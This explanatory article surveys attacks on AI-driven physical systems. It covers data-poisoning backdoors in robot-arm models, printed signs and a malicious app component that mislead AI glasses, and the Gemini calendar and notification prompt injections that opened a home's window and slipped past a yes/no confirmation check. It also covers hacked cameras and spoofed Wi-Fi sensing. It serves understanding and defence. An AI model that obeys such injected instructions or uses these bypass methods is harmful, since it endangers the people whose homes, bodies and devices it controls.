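Guo and colleagues built a backdoor that activates when a six-jointed robot arm starts a task from a particular, slightly unusual pose. The poisoned training recordings pair that pose with the reverse of the correct movements, so the model learns to move the arm the wrong way. This makes the arm fail, but doesn't let the attacker choose a specific harmful action.

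The team tested five models on a real, low-cost SO-101 arm, which had to place a block in a bin, open a drawer, press a button, insert a peg and push a tennis ball. When the trigger was present, the arm failed 89.5% to 98.3% of the time. Without it, the backdoored models' success rates were at most 3.7 percentage points below those of clean models, a difference that could easily be due to chance in 100 trials.

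Two earlier backdoors triggered by visible objects caused failure only 36% to 76% of the time on the same arm, though in simulation they worked about as well as the pose trigger. This fits Guo and colleagues' explanation that lighting and viewpoint change how an object looks in a real room, while joint readings stay similar.

The backdoor had no visible effect on two of the models in long simulated tasks. They failed 43% to 46% of the time with the trigger pose, but already failed more than half the time without it.

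The attacker also has to set the arm's starting pose, which Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician doing during calibration. A technician could sabotage the arm in simpler ways, but a slightly odd starting pose leaves no damaged part or strange object behind.

SilentDrift, the attack by Xu and colleagues that lets small errors add up over an action chunk, uses a visible trigger but hides the harmful motion. The added error grows smoothly from zero, so a filter for sudden jerks has little to detect.

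The researchers poisoned one demonstration per task, about 2% of the data. In LIBERO, the trigger cut one model's success rate from 95.3% to about 6% and π0's from 92.4% to about 7%. They report attack success rates of 93.2% and 92.7%, which are the shares of normal successes that the attack removes. Guo and colleagues count all failures with the trigger present, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

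| | MuTRAP | State Backdoor | SilentDrift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker tampers with | Soft prompt or the data used to train it | Demonstrations | Demonstrations |
| Trigger | A word in the request | The arm's starting pose | A coloured disc in the camera image |
| Effect | A chosen harmful plan | Task failure | A near miss, then task failure |
| Physical test | One demonstration, no success rate | Five tasks on a real arm | None |

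SilentDrift's trigger would be hard to use in a real room. In the simulation, software adds the disc to the image when the hand comes within 15 cm of the object. If the disc appears only when the hand is 5 cm away, the drift has too little time to build up. In a real room, an attacker would have to make a mark come into view at the right moment or tamper with the camera feed. The evidence that State Backdoor threatens real arms is therefore much stronger.

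*TrapVLA* (2026) introduces a backdoor that gives the attacker more choice over how a VLA fails than earlier attacks did. Different text triggers cause specific failures that the attacker has set up in advance.

### Other models and later retraining

For the patch, texture and freezing attacks, the attacker needs the weights of the model used to compute the pattern. This would be a major obstacle if every robot ran a secret model, but many developers start from open ones. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker could compute a patch on the public version and use it against a company's private, fine-tuned copy.

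Their own results suggest that control doesn't transfer well, even between closely related models. A patch that succeeded 48.1% of the time on one version of MolmoAct succeeded 18.4% of the time on another. With InstructVLA, success fell from 33.1% to 9.2% when the attack was transferred to a version that also received readings of the robot's state. Rewording the user's instruction, without changing the model, cut success on one InstructVLA task from 67.4% to 25.1%, although MolmoAct was hardly affected.

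Attacks that only make a robot fail transfer to other models better than attacks that force a chosen action. Textures that Chen and colleagues computed for OpenVLA made π0 fail 34.5% to 44.1% of the time and π0.5 fail 27.8% to 36.5% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. Normally, neither model failed more than 7.2% of the time. Keeping a model's weights secret may therefore protect a robot fairly well against being made to take a chosen harmful action, but less well against being made to fail.

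Poisoned data avoids this obstacle because the victim trains the flaw into whatever model they use. When Guo and colleagues used one model to search for a trigger pose and then tried that pose against another, the attack's success rate varied by less than five percentage points.

Later training can weaken a backdoor. Guo and colleagues tested this while proposing a benign use for their method, in which a dataset's owner sets an arm to a secret pose to check whether someone trained a model on the data. A little fine-tuning left the hidden behaviour almost intact, and longer fine-tuning gradually weakened it but didn't reliably erase it. A robot's owner would struggle to know when to stop fine-tuning, because they can't test for a trigger they don't know about. Cutting up to 10% of a model's neurons, another common remedy, left the attack's success rate above 90%.

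MuTRAP should be easier to remove, because the backdoor is in the soft prompt, not the language model. The owner can discard the soft prompt and train a new one. But if the new training data comes from the same supplier, the new prompt may also contain the backdoor.

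## What can go wrong with AI glasses and other wearables?

AI glasses can't move on their own, so an attacker who wants to cause physical harm with them has to influence what the wearer does, usually by making the assistant give a false answer. Sighted wearers can often check the answer against what they see, but blind wearers, who are among the people who gain most from the glasses, may have no quick way to check. Singapore Law Watch gives the example of Andy Evans, who told the BBC that his Ray-Ban Meta glasses alert him to obstacles and let him order food in restaurants again.

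Some hobbyists have also let their glasses take actions. Road to VR's *Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Get Massive Utility Boost* describes VisionClaw, which connects the glasses to Google's Gemini Live. When the wearer wants to send an email or a message, Gemini Live passes the request to an AI agent called OpenClaw. Gizmodo's *Please Don’t Hack Your Ray-Ban Smart Glasses to Buy Things for You* warns against modifying the glasses to make purchases. In such a system, a misleading sign could lead to a purchase before the wearer had time to doubt the sign.

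### What happens to a question

Suppose a blind person wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses stops in a corridor, says "Hey Meta" and asks whether it is safe to keep walking. The glasses record the question, take a picture and send both through the Meta AI app on the wearer's phone to Meta's servers. A model there writes an answer, and the glasses speak it. An attacker could put up a sign in the corridor to mislead the model, tamper with the software on the glasses or phone, or try to steal stored copies of the recording and picture.

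In *Seeing the Evidence*, Panta, Alsmadi and Baggili looked for those copies using a first-generation pair of glasses and an Android tablet. Pictures that the wearer had asked the assistant about stayed in the app even after the researchers deleted the wearer's media and the conversation and factory-reset the glasses. Clearing the app's cache or uninstalling the app removed them. Meta's servers also kept the conversations until the researchers deleted the voice activity, and reminders remained even then.

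A thief would struggle to read the copies in the app. An ordinary backup of the app produced a 47-byte file with no useful content, so the researchers needed root access to the tablet. Root access let them read the assistant's answers and the coordinates of each video, but not those of photos. They ran the full procedure only once, on old firmware, and newer versions may store less.

### Dangerous answers without an attacker

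On 19 November 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), advised people not to buy AI camera glasses. It had examined six pairs, priced between 50 and 500 euros according to Metronieuws' *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens test 6 AI-brillen* (2026), and tested two at length in staged situations. During a simulated resuscitation, one pair repeatedly reported that an ambulance was on its way, although nobody had called one. Blik op Nieuws' *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* adds that the glasses made mistakes with medicine leaflets and extreme-weather warnings.

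The press reports give examples but no error rates. TechRadar's *AI smart glasses falsely claimed an ambulance was on its way* notes that AP has not said which brand made which mistake. These mistakes were accidents, but they would also help an attacker go unnoticed, because a wearer who has heard the glasses make mistakes before would have little reason to suspect that someone had planted the latest one.

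### Signs and stickers

*Evil Vizier* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether objects in a room could mislead the assistant on real Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Stickers on a packet of biscuits made the assistant name the wrong brand and the wrong number of calories. When the wearer asked what a computer screen showed, text on the screen made the assistant announce a sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora.

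The team also asked about scenes with an obvious hazard and no planted text. The assistant explained how to wash a pile of dishes but did not mention the mobile phone among them. It also gave a heating time for a bowl in a microwave that held a metal spoon and no food. GPT-4o, running on a Meta Quest 3 headset, also missed the phone but warned about metal in the microwave.

*Evil Vizier* reports no success rates for these attacks. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured success rates, but for 12 general-purpose models rather than the glasses' own assistant. They placed printed text in rooms, took more than 200 photographs with Meta smart glasses and gave the photographs to the models. Three of their attacks tried to make a model refuse its task, send the wearer the wrong way or describe a hazard as safe. The others tried to elicit offensive language, an unfair description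 of a person or a one-sided account of an event.

The signs in *CHAI* had to work from many viewpoints, but the attacker knew the robot's instruction in advance. An attacker who leaves a sign by a staircase doesn't know what the next wearer will ask, so the text in this attack had to work for many possible questions. GPT-5.2 wrote candidate texts of up to 15 words, and the researchers scored each one by the share of likely questions for which it produced the answer the attacker wanted.

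The standard for a successful attack was fairly strict. If the exit was on the left, the model had to say it was on the right without attributing this to the planted text. If an answer mentions a sign, the wearer at least has something to question.

The table gives results for six of the models on photographs taken in bright light from within two metres. The second figure in each cell is the success rate after the researchers added a filter.

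| Model | Refuses the task | Gives the wrong direction | Calls a hazard safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% → 15% | 100% → 12% | 100% → 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% → 4% | 23% → 0% | 88% → 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% → 0% | 54% → 8% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% → 8% | 31% → 4% | 69% → 12% |
| GPT-4o | 35% → 4% | 0% | 62% → 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% → 12% | 0% | 62% → 23% |

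Most of these models are now old, and the samples were small. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests 26 photographs per task, so one photograph changes a result by about four percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 60% for real scenes, probably because that figure averages several tasks.

A model's resistance to one attack was a poor guide to its resistance to another. Gemini 3 Flash never called a hazard safe, but it gave the wrong direction about half the time and described people unfairly in 92% of cases. The smaller Qwen3-VL-30B gave the wrong direction 96% of the time, although the similar Qwen3-VL-32B mostly resisted written text in Samarakoon and Muthugala's robot sorting task. The difference may come from the wording or the task, and it makes a single test of "resistance to signs" hard to trust.

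Distance limited the attack more than light or viewing angle did. As the distance increased from one metre to 2.5 metres, the success rate across the tasks fell from 67% to 29% against Qwen3-VL-235B and from 26% to zero against GPT-4o. Larger lettering might work from further away, but other people would also be more likely to notice it.

Li and colleagues therefore tried text in Chinese or German, which many wearers can't read, and fluorescent ink that appears only under ultraviolet light. Shrinking the text is less promising. At a distance of 35 cm, someone with normal eyesight can make out details of about 0.1 mm. A camera 4,032 pixels wide with a 100-degree view covers

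2 × 350 × tan(50°) / 4,032 ≈ 0.21 mm

with each pixel at that distance, so the wearer would see the tiny letters before the camera could. This calculation comes from Kwon (2026), in *SEOYUN*, and a camera with zoom would change the result. None of these disguises would be needed to fool a blind wearer, though they could stop a passer-by from taking the sign down.

The filter in the table finds text in the picture and asks a small language model to rate each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. It blurs anything rated above 0.7 before the main model sees the picture. This cut most attack success rates by more than 80%, but Claude Sonnet 4 still called a hazard safe in 23% of cases. The researchers also say that heavy blurring may remove useful text. A false label, such as one calling a staircase a ramp, would probably be harder to catch because it doesn't give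 an order.

They also built a defence that works inside the model. It compares the model's internal representations of the original and blurred pictures, then reduces any unusually large differences. On Llama-3.2-11B, it cut the rate of wrong directions from 35% to 8%. But it relies on the filter to blur the picture, so text that the filter misses could get past both defences.

### Attacks through an app

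Attackers can also mislead a headset's wearer from inside an augmented reality app, which adds virtual objects to the wearer's view. Developers often build these apps from components that other people wrote. Zhang and colleagues hid malicious code in such a component and tested it on three more systems.

On the Quest 3, the code detected when the wearer was asking the assistant a question and sent its own just afterwards. The second answer played over the first, so the wearer heard the attacker's answer. In one test, the wearer asked where the door was and heard that it was opposite the left side, when it was on the left.

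On an Android system that labels objects, the code added faint text to the view, which the software sent to the model in a screenshot. The text raised the displayed price of a drink to $9,999, and similar text could suppress an allergy warning. On Microsoft's HoloLens 2, where a model writes code for virtual objects, altered requests produced code that blocked the wearer's controls or revealed the wearer's location. GPT-5 caught only six of 14 HoloLens attacks when asked to look for them in both the requests and the resulting code.

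Unlike sticker attacks, these attacks require a malicious component in the software. App stores and developers can look for such components, but nobody can inspect every wall and packet a wearer might look at.

### Using the same text to stop cheating

An exam authority might want an AI model to obey text that the wearer didn't write. Korean media have reported attempts to cheat with AI glasses in national exams. Kwon proposes printing notices on exam papers to make AI models refuse to answer when a candidate photographs a question with camera glasses.

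*SEOYUN* is a design and a test plan, with no results yet. Kwon has collected 88 candidate questions and plans to compare at least 13 versions of each: a clean one, a notice in three positions, and three other wordings in the same three positions. The main measure is how often the model reveals the correct answer. Counting refusals could mislead, because a model may refuse to help with an exam and then solve the problem anyway.

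A candidate could get around the notice by cropping it out, copying the question by hand or choosing a model that ignores it. The notice also conflicts with defences against malicious signs, because a model trained to ignore instructions in pictures would ignore it too. Kwon suggests an authenticated marker that AI companies agree to honour during an exam. The companies would have to prevent people from copying the marker, or anyone could stick one on a bus timetable and stop a blind traveller's glasses from reading the timetable.

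### Running unapproved software on the glasses

In November 2026, a security researcher known as Paula published a way to run her own software on Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Meta lets outside developers connect their apps to the glasses through a helper program that the owner's phone installs. Up to firmware version 126, the glasses didn't check that this program came from Meta, so Paula was able to replace it with a modified version (Arntz, 2026, *Researcher bypassed Meta smart glasses' safeguards to run her own code*). The glasses had no screen, so her program signaled its status with beeps.

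This gave her a command line on the glasses, though without root access. Firmware 127 added a check of the program's digital signature, which should have blocked this. But the phone also sent the glasses a settings file that could turn off the check, and the glasses didn't verify that the file was unaltered. Paula changed the file and got back in. According to Cybernews' *Watch Me*, Meta now seems to have fixed this too. She says her access made it easier to look for other weaknesses, and she has promised to publish more.

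The attack required control of the paired phone, so a stranger on the street could not have carried it out alone. Paula didn't show that her program could reach the camera or stored recordings. Cybernews writes that the security company Malwarebytes warned that an attacker could take complete control of the glasses, but Arntz, who wrote the Malwarebytes article, says only that the person running the code would be the one controlling the phone.

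AP found a more direct threat to wearers in several of the six pairs it examined, where someone nearby could connect without permission, watch recordings or operate the camera. It is unclear from the reports whether these were the cheapest pairs, though Malwarebytes had called some cheaper smart glasses a security disaster in September. Expensive brands have had serious flaws too. Baz and Guzu described a Bluetooth flaw in Meta's first generation of smart glasses that let them run code remotely.

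### Who sees and hears the recordings

Some recordings reach other people without any hacking. In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that contractors in Nairobi, Kenya, were reviewing material from Meta's glasses to help train its AI. The workers told the newspapers they had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank cards and private messages, according to BGR's *New Investigation Reveals Smart Glasses Are Recording Your Most Private Moments*. Software is supposed to blur faces first, but the workers said it sometimes fails.

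Meta replied that recordings stay on the user's device unless the user shares them. Fox News' *Meta smart glasses privacy concerns grow* quotes Meta as saying that it sometimes uses contractors to review content people share with Meta AI, and that it filters this content to protect privacy. Meta's terms also state that review of conversations with its AI "may be automated or manual (human)".

Meta's reply and the workers' accounts can both be true. A wearer who asks the assistant about a room has to send it a picture of the room, and may not think of this as sharing. The newspapers found that users can't opt out of this processing if they want the AI features. The evidence comes from interviews with workers, so it's unclear how often a person then looks at the material.

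By default, Meta stores voice recordings its glasses make after the wake phrase for up to a year, WeLiveSecurity reports. In October, owners reported that their glasses had recorded private conversations without the wake phrase. Meta says it has fixed the fault but hasn't explained what caused it or what happened to the audio, according to *Meta glasses caught recording conversations without wake phrase* (Arntz, 2026).

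Other wearables, such as the AI devices made by Bee, Limitless and Plaud, record conversations, and *Everyone's About to Be Wearing Camera Glasses, Which is a Privacy Nightmare* (onlinesafety, 2026) points out that the people nearby may never have agreed to this. Wearables are also vulnerable to conventional data theft. Researchers at Charles Darwin University have hacked wearable devices and accessed their users' data, according to Cybersecurity News' *Smart Glasses and Security*. A pendant or earbud without a camera can't read a malicious sign, but a stranger's voice could in principle plant an instruction in its transcript.

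### The wearer and the bystander

For bystanders, the attacker may be the owner of the glasses. Panta and colleagues cite the FBI's disclosure that the man behind the New Orleans attack had used Ray-Ban Meta glasses for reconnaissance. He didn't need to hack the glasses because they are designed to film.

People usually notice when someone points a phone at them to film. The digital rights group EFF argues that glasses remove this cue, leaving only a small light to show that they are recording. Android Authority's *Modders are turning Ray-Ban Meta glasses into spy gear* (2026) found people charging $50 to $100 to destroy the light without triggering the software that should then block the camera, although Meta has said that nobody can disable the light.

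Until recently, owners of Meta's glasses could hide the recording light without paying. The glasses checked whether the light was covered only when a recording began, so a wearer could start filming and then cover it. Meta began releasing a fix in August, according to Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026). AP later tested six pairs of glasses, and most kept filming with the light covered, although their makers had said they would not.

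Bystanders have few ways to protect themselves. An Android app called Nearby Glasses scans for the Bluetooth signals of smart glasses, but ID.nl's *AI-camerabril kopen* explains that the app may react to other products from the same maker and can't detect whether the glasses are filming.

The argument over Paula's work also concerns the interests of both wearers and bystanders. Some commenters on the forum Hacker News said that people should be free to run their own software on glasses they have bought. Others replied that locked firmware is the main thing that keeps the glasses from being used to spy on people. Both sides have a point, but disabling a recording light puts everyone in view at risk, unlike changing the software on a laptop, which mostly puts the owner at risk.

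Face recognition is harder to settle. *Crypto-Funded Chinese Peptide Labs Are Booming*, a roundup of WIRED's reporting, says WIRED found dormant face recognition code in Meta's companion app, which is on more than 50 million phones. If Meta activated it, the glasses could name people by comparing faces with a gallery on the wearer's phone. A blind wearer might reasonably want to know which friend has just walked in, but a woman avoiding a former partner has an equally good reason not to want a stranger's glasses to identify her. Limiting the gallery to people who have agreed to be in it would protect her and still help the blind wearer.

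If a court bans sales of Meta's glasses, the Dutch consumer association wants an exception for people who need them for medical reasons. An exception wouldn't make the glasses' answers more reliable. AP's vice chair, Monique Verdier, says the glasses are currently too dangerous even for people with poor sight, although AP accepts that the glasses could be valuable to this group. Weighing the danger against the value for someone like Evans also requires knowing how well he managed without the glasses, which AP's staged tests did not measure.

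Much of what bystanders want, such as a working recording light and a Bluetooth connection that strangers can't join, would not make the assistant less useful to a blind wearer. Human review does involve a trade-off between bystanders' privacy and usefulness, because corrected examples can make the assistant's answers more accurate. Meta could reduce the harm to bystanders' privacy by using pictures from volunteers who know that someone will look at their pictures.

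## What happens when homes, cameras and radio sensors feed an AI agent?

Few people have any say over the door cameras, traffic cameras and Wi-Fi routers they pass in a day, whereas they can take off their own AI glasses. Many people and programs rely on data from this sensing infrastructure, yet hardly anyone inspects it once it works. For example, a hallway motion sensor could serve a burglar alarm, the heating and an AI agent that locks the front door at night. Anyone who falsifies the sensor's readings feeds false data to all three systems, and the household may look for the fault in the lock.

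If a language model controls a home, an attacker may be able to manipulate it through a sentence in the owner's calendar, without tampering with any sensor.

### From a calendar invitation to an open window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation that made Google's Gemini assistant open a window, switch on a boiler and turn on the lights in a home. They attacked the publicly available assistant, using only their own accounts and surroundings.

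In Gemini, one language model, the orchestrator, handles the user's requests and passes tasks to smaller agents for the calendar, email or Google Home, the service that controls household devices. Google had tried to keep these agents apart. None of them could start another, and each kept its working material private, except for the answer it returned to the orchestrator. The attack travelled in that answer:

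invitation title → Calendar agent → orchestrator → Google Home agent → window

The attack began when the user asked about upcoming meetings. The Calendar agent fetched their titles, and the orchestrator treated the title written by the attackers as an instruction. Gemini's safeguards prevented outside text from immediately triggering an unrelated agent, so the attackers instructed the orchestrator to wait for an ordinary remark, such as a thank-you, before calling Google Home. The window then received a valid command from its owner's account, so better security on its network connection would not have stopped the attack. In the Wuhan survey's classification, this attack enters through context and memory.

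The attacker needs the victim's email address, and the invitation has to appear in the victim's calendar. Some users accept invitations only from people they know, but Nassi and colleagues point out that this setting gives little protection against a colleague or former friend, who may want the victim's window open.

To rate the danger, they adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a security standard for cars. A threat's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and user involvement, with high scores for easy attacks. By their definitions, the household attacks average

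(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as very likely. They rated the open window critical, and the boiler and lights high. The window owes its top rating to privacy, because someone could photograph the occupant through it. The risk of burglary alone would have made it "very high". They put the share of all their threats rated high or worse at 73%, although their written list gives ten of 14, which is 71%.

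For a home with a full set of defences, they lowered the ratings to medium for the window and low for the boiler and lights. They based these ratings on judgement and did not test the defences. They assumed that an attacker would now need AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. These assumptions lower the average score to 7/6 (about 1.17). The "unlikely" band ends at 1.2, so one more point on any of the five scores not already at the maximum would have kept the window at high.

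Google learned of the attacks on 22 February 2025. By late June, it had extended user confirmations to sensitive operations such as controlling devices, tightened its handling of suspicious links and improved a classifier that filters out malicious instructions. It reran the original attacks with many variations to check the fixes. Google called the scenarios theoretical in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on its live product.

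### A yes to the wrong question

SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes how Or Yair, one of the three researchers, regained control of windows, boilers and lights after those fixes, this time through text in a message notification. Gemini on Android can read notifications aloud, including those from WhatsApp, Slack and SMS, so anyone who could make a notification appear on the phone could add text to the model's input.

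Google's new checks blocked Yair's old delayed instruction every time. By trial and error, he worked out that Gemini probably compared the user's latest reply with its own latest output to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission. So he had Gemini ask two questions at once. One asked for permission to open the window, but in a language the user didn't know or in on-screen text that wasn't read aloud. The other was harmless, and when the user heard it and said yes, the check matched that answer to the question about the window.

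Confirmation failed here because the software checked the conversation record, which differed from what the user had noticed. Voice assistants are especially prone to this because they open the microphone after asking a question, and a driver who relies on the voice may never look at the screen.

Yair also planted a false name for the user in Gemini's long-term memory, which the 2025 attack had failed to do, and scheduled a daily reading of the user's recent messages. The memory belongs to the account, so it would carry over from the user's phone to a smart speaker. A false name does little harm, but if an agent consulted its memory before unlocking the door, a false memory about who may enter the house could lead it to let in the wrong person. The door scenario is an inference that Yair didn't test.

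SafeBreach reported the attack on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's June statement about its defences. This counts against the estimate that getting past good defences would take months and a cluster of processors. It doesn't refute the estimate, because Google's defences were not exactly the set that Nassi and colleagues had rated, and Yair already knew the system unusually well.

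On 14 November 2025, Google confirmed that an improved classifier stopped the new attack. Google made the change on its servers, so users had nothing to install. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique against real victims, and noted that users can also stop Gemini from reading notifications.

The classifier makes such attacks harder but doesn't remove their cause, which is the same weakness that lets a sign redirect a robot. Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, argues that no defence can block these attacks as a class while language models work as they do now. Google also writes that the problem can't be solved once and then left alone. But Schneier's argument is about the model, and a household can still limit which windows and other devices the model controls.

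Both Gemini attacks also needed the user to ask for something first. Nassi and colleagues expect later attacks to work without a request, on assistants that process each message as it arrives. A household agent that automatically reads every notification and sensor report would be exposed in the same way.

### Cameras in the Iran war

Unlike the attacks on Gemini, which researchers staged, the 2026 attacks on street and building cameras came from real adversaries. Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) reports a sharp rise in attempts to break into internet-connected cameras from 28 February, when the US-Israeli war on Iran began. The attempts targeted cameras from two Chinese makers, Hikvision and Dahua, in Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, Lebanon and Cyprus. Check Point attributes the servers and commercial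 VPN connections used in the attempts to several groups linked to Iran.

The attackers looked for five known flaws and did not need an AI model in the camera. Two of the flaws let an outsider get past the login check, and three let an outsider run commands or code on the cameras or related systems. The makers had issued patches for all five, and the oldest flaw dates from 2017. SharkNinja could protect its vacuums with one change to its cloud, but each camera's owner had to install an update.

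Check Point observed the attempts directly but did not report how many cameras were attacked or taken over. ThaiCERT's *Iranian Hackers Target CCTV Cameras in Israel and the Middle East* (2026) puts the number targeted in the hundreds, but that figure does not show how many attempts succeeded.

The military purpose is an inference. Check Point notes that the same countries had come under missile attack linked to Iran, which it considers consistent with using cameras to assess damage after a strike and perhaps, in some cases, to prepare for one. The best-known case dates from the war of June 2025. According to ASIS International's *Nation-States Use Compromised Surveillance Cameras for Targeting, Report Says*, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, Yossi Karadi, said that Iranian forces took control of a street camera outside the Weizmann Institute of Science just before a ballistic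 missile hit the building. Karadi speaks for one side in the conflict. If his account is right, the timing suggests a link with the strike. It does not show whether Iran used the pictures to choose the target, correct its aim or assess the damage.

Shykevich (2026), the head of Check Point's threat intelligence group, adds in the presentation *IP Cameras in Modern Warfare* that attempted attacks on Hikvision cameras in Israel rose by 1,200% during the June war. In a broader count, Hikvision made 42% of the cameras that attackers exploited and Dahua made 10%. Hikvision's popularity may explain part of its share, though Nozomi Networks' *IP Cameras in Modern Warfare* reports that the brand makes up only just over 10% of the cameras the company monitors. Check Point and Nozomi watch different networks, so the comparison is loose.

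Check Point also suggests that a wave of camera attacks could warn of coming missile strikes, but its dates show that such a warning would be hard to use. Attempts on cameras in Israel and Qatar rose on 14 and 15 January, when Iran had closed its airspace and reportedly expected an American strike, but the war began more than six weeks later. Check Point matches further waves to a US commander's visit to Israel on 24 January and to Iranian fears of an attack in early February, but that month was so tense that almost any wave would have fallen near some alarming event.

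Other states do the same. ASIS International cites Israeli intelligence sources who told the *Financial Times* that they used live data from Tehran's traffic cameras to learn the routine of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, before his assassination. Nozomi Networks, describing the same reporting, says Israel hacked nearly all of the city's traffic cameras, which Iran had used to watch its own citizens. In 2025, more than 20 agencies warned of a Russian campaign against cameras at logistics and technology companies. Peter W. Singer, who studies warfare at the New America Foundation, says hacking cameras is appealing because the adversary has already put them all over the city.

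In all these cases, the intruders reportedly wanted to watch through the cameras. If an AI agent acted on a camera's feed, intruders would also have a reason to alter it. Someone who controlled a gate camera might replace its picture with one of an empty driveway, or add written instructions to the image, and an agent that relied on the feed could open the gate. Check Point reports no such attacks, but an intruder who can run code on a camera could potentially alter its feed in these ways.

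### How Wi-Fi can detect a fall

Radio sensors can detect movement without a camera. A Wi-Fi signal reaches a receiver both directly and by bouncing off walls, furniture and people. To correct the resulting distortion, the receiver estimates how the surroundings have changed the signal's strength and phase (the position of the wave in its cycle) at many frequencies. This estimate, called channel state information, is used to improve reception, but it also changes when somebody moves.

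At 5.56 GHz, a frequency in one of the ordinary Wi-Fi bands, a radio wave is about 5.4 cm long. Suppose a sleeping person's chest rises 5 mm towards a transmitter and receiver that stand side by side. The reflected path becomes 10 mm shorter, almost a fifth of a wavelength, and the phase shifts accordingly. Someone walking towards the devices at speed v changes the frequency of the reflection by

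f = 2v / λ,

where λ is the wavelength. At one metre a second, that is about 37 cycles a second. A machine learning model learns which patterns go with walking, sitting or breathing. A fall should appear as a burst of fast movement followed by near stillness.

Radar also detects reflected radio waves, but it sends out a signal for that purpose and can calculate an object's distance from the delay of the echo. Wi-Fi sensing is cheaper because the router is already there, and it can monitor an older person in the bathroom without a camera. Home security products that use it are on sale, and a 2025 standard, IEEE 802.11bf, builds sensing into Wi-Fi.

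### Altering the data

In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) measured how easily small changes to Wi-Fi channel state information (CSI) mislead the models that read it. They trained five kinds of model to recognise either an activity or a person, using four public datasets, two from a laboratory and two from everyday settings with commercial devices. They sent no false radio signals, but altered the data after the receiver had produced it and before the model read it. An attacker would therefore need to have already compromised the sensing device or find some way to produce the same changes from outside.

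In half of the tests, the changes also had to resemble real radio effects, which spread smoothly across time, neighbouring frequencies and antennas. The table gives the average attack success rates when the attacker knew the model completely.

| Task and data | Any small change | Only changes that resemble radio effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity, laboratory | 53.5% | 27.1% |
| Activity, everyday settings | 75.4% | 19.3% |
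| Identity, laboratory | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| Identity, everyday settings | 2.2% | 5.4% |

Attack success rates varied widely around the averages. On the laboratory activity data, attacks succeeded 3% of the time when the attacker could add a ten-thousandth of the signal's energy, and 65% when the attacker could add about a third. Attacks succeeded 4% of the time against the simplest model and 61% against the most vulnerable. When the attacker computed realistic changes on one model and used them on another, success rates on the activity tasks averaged only 3.5% and 5.0%.

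Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that models that identify people are inherently harder to fool than models that recognize activities. Their tests can't fully support this, because an attack on an activity model succeeded if it caused any wrong answer, while an attack on an identity model had to make it pick a particular wrong person, which is harder.

The paper's main result is that realistic limits greatly weaken attacks on activity recognition, which is good news for defenders. But this result applies to an attacker who slightly alters a real measurement until the model errs. An attacker who can reproduce the radio reflections of a different event doesn't need the model to err.

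### Altering the room

Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, did this with a metasurface, a flat board whose reflection of radio waves a computer can change. Theirs measured 36 by 25 cm, a little larger than a sheet of office paper, and carried 256 elements. Each element could reflect a wave normally or turn it upside down, which gives 2²⁵⁶ possible settings. The receiver then measures

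H = H_static + H_event + H_meta(c),

where H_static is the direct signal and the reflections from walls and furniture, H_event is the contribution of a moving person, and H_meta(c) is that of the board in setting c. In a room where nothing moves, H_event is zero. The attacker records a real event, such as someone walking, and looks for a series of settings that makes H_meta imitate it. Trying them all is impossible, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict the effect of each setting and searched with its help.

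An attacker usually can't see the victim's measurements, so the team tried five ways of learning what the board does to them.

| What the attacker can do | Equipment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control the transmitting device | Laboratory analyser | Close copies of walking, clapping and sitting down |
| Overhear the unencrypted reports that Wi-Fi devices exchange about reception | Ordinary Wi-Fi devices | Three breathing monitors gave 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute for a faked rate of 10 |
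| Place an antenna in the room | Ordinary Wi-Fi devices | Activity classifier chose the faked activity 58% of the time |
| Build a replica of the set-up elsewhere | Ordinary Wi-Fi devices | Classifier chose the faked activity 34% of the time |
| Measure an object's reflections on one visit | Laboratory analyser | The board resembled that object more than any other object tested |

The classifier chose between five activities, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. It was right on 92% of genuine recordings. Much of the replica's weakness came from the recordings the attacker started with, since the classifier recognised only 46.7% of even those. Results varied between test rounds by about ten percentage points with the antenna and 13 with the replica.

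Kortz and colleagues ran these tests in still rooms, with physical access to the site and the board close to the devices. The prepared settings can stop working when furniture or people move, although an attacker who overhears the reports can keep adjusting them. Events are also harder to copy when the sensor has little noise and compares many antennas and frequencies. The breathing result is strong evidence that one class of monitor is vulnerable under favourable conditions, and the activity results show that the attack can work there too, but unreliably.

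The same team describes every sensing system, including cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), as a chain:

X → Y → M → f → X̂

A sensor turns the signal from an event into a measurement. Software then extracts features from the measurement, such as the speed of a movement, and infers what the event was. An adversarial patch leaves the measurement close to the truth and exploits a weakness in the software, so a better model can resist it. If the attacker makes the measurement match a different event, even a perfect model will give the wrong answer.

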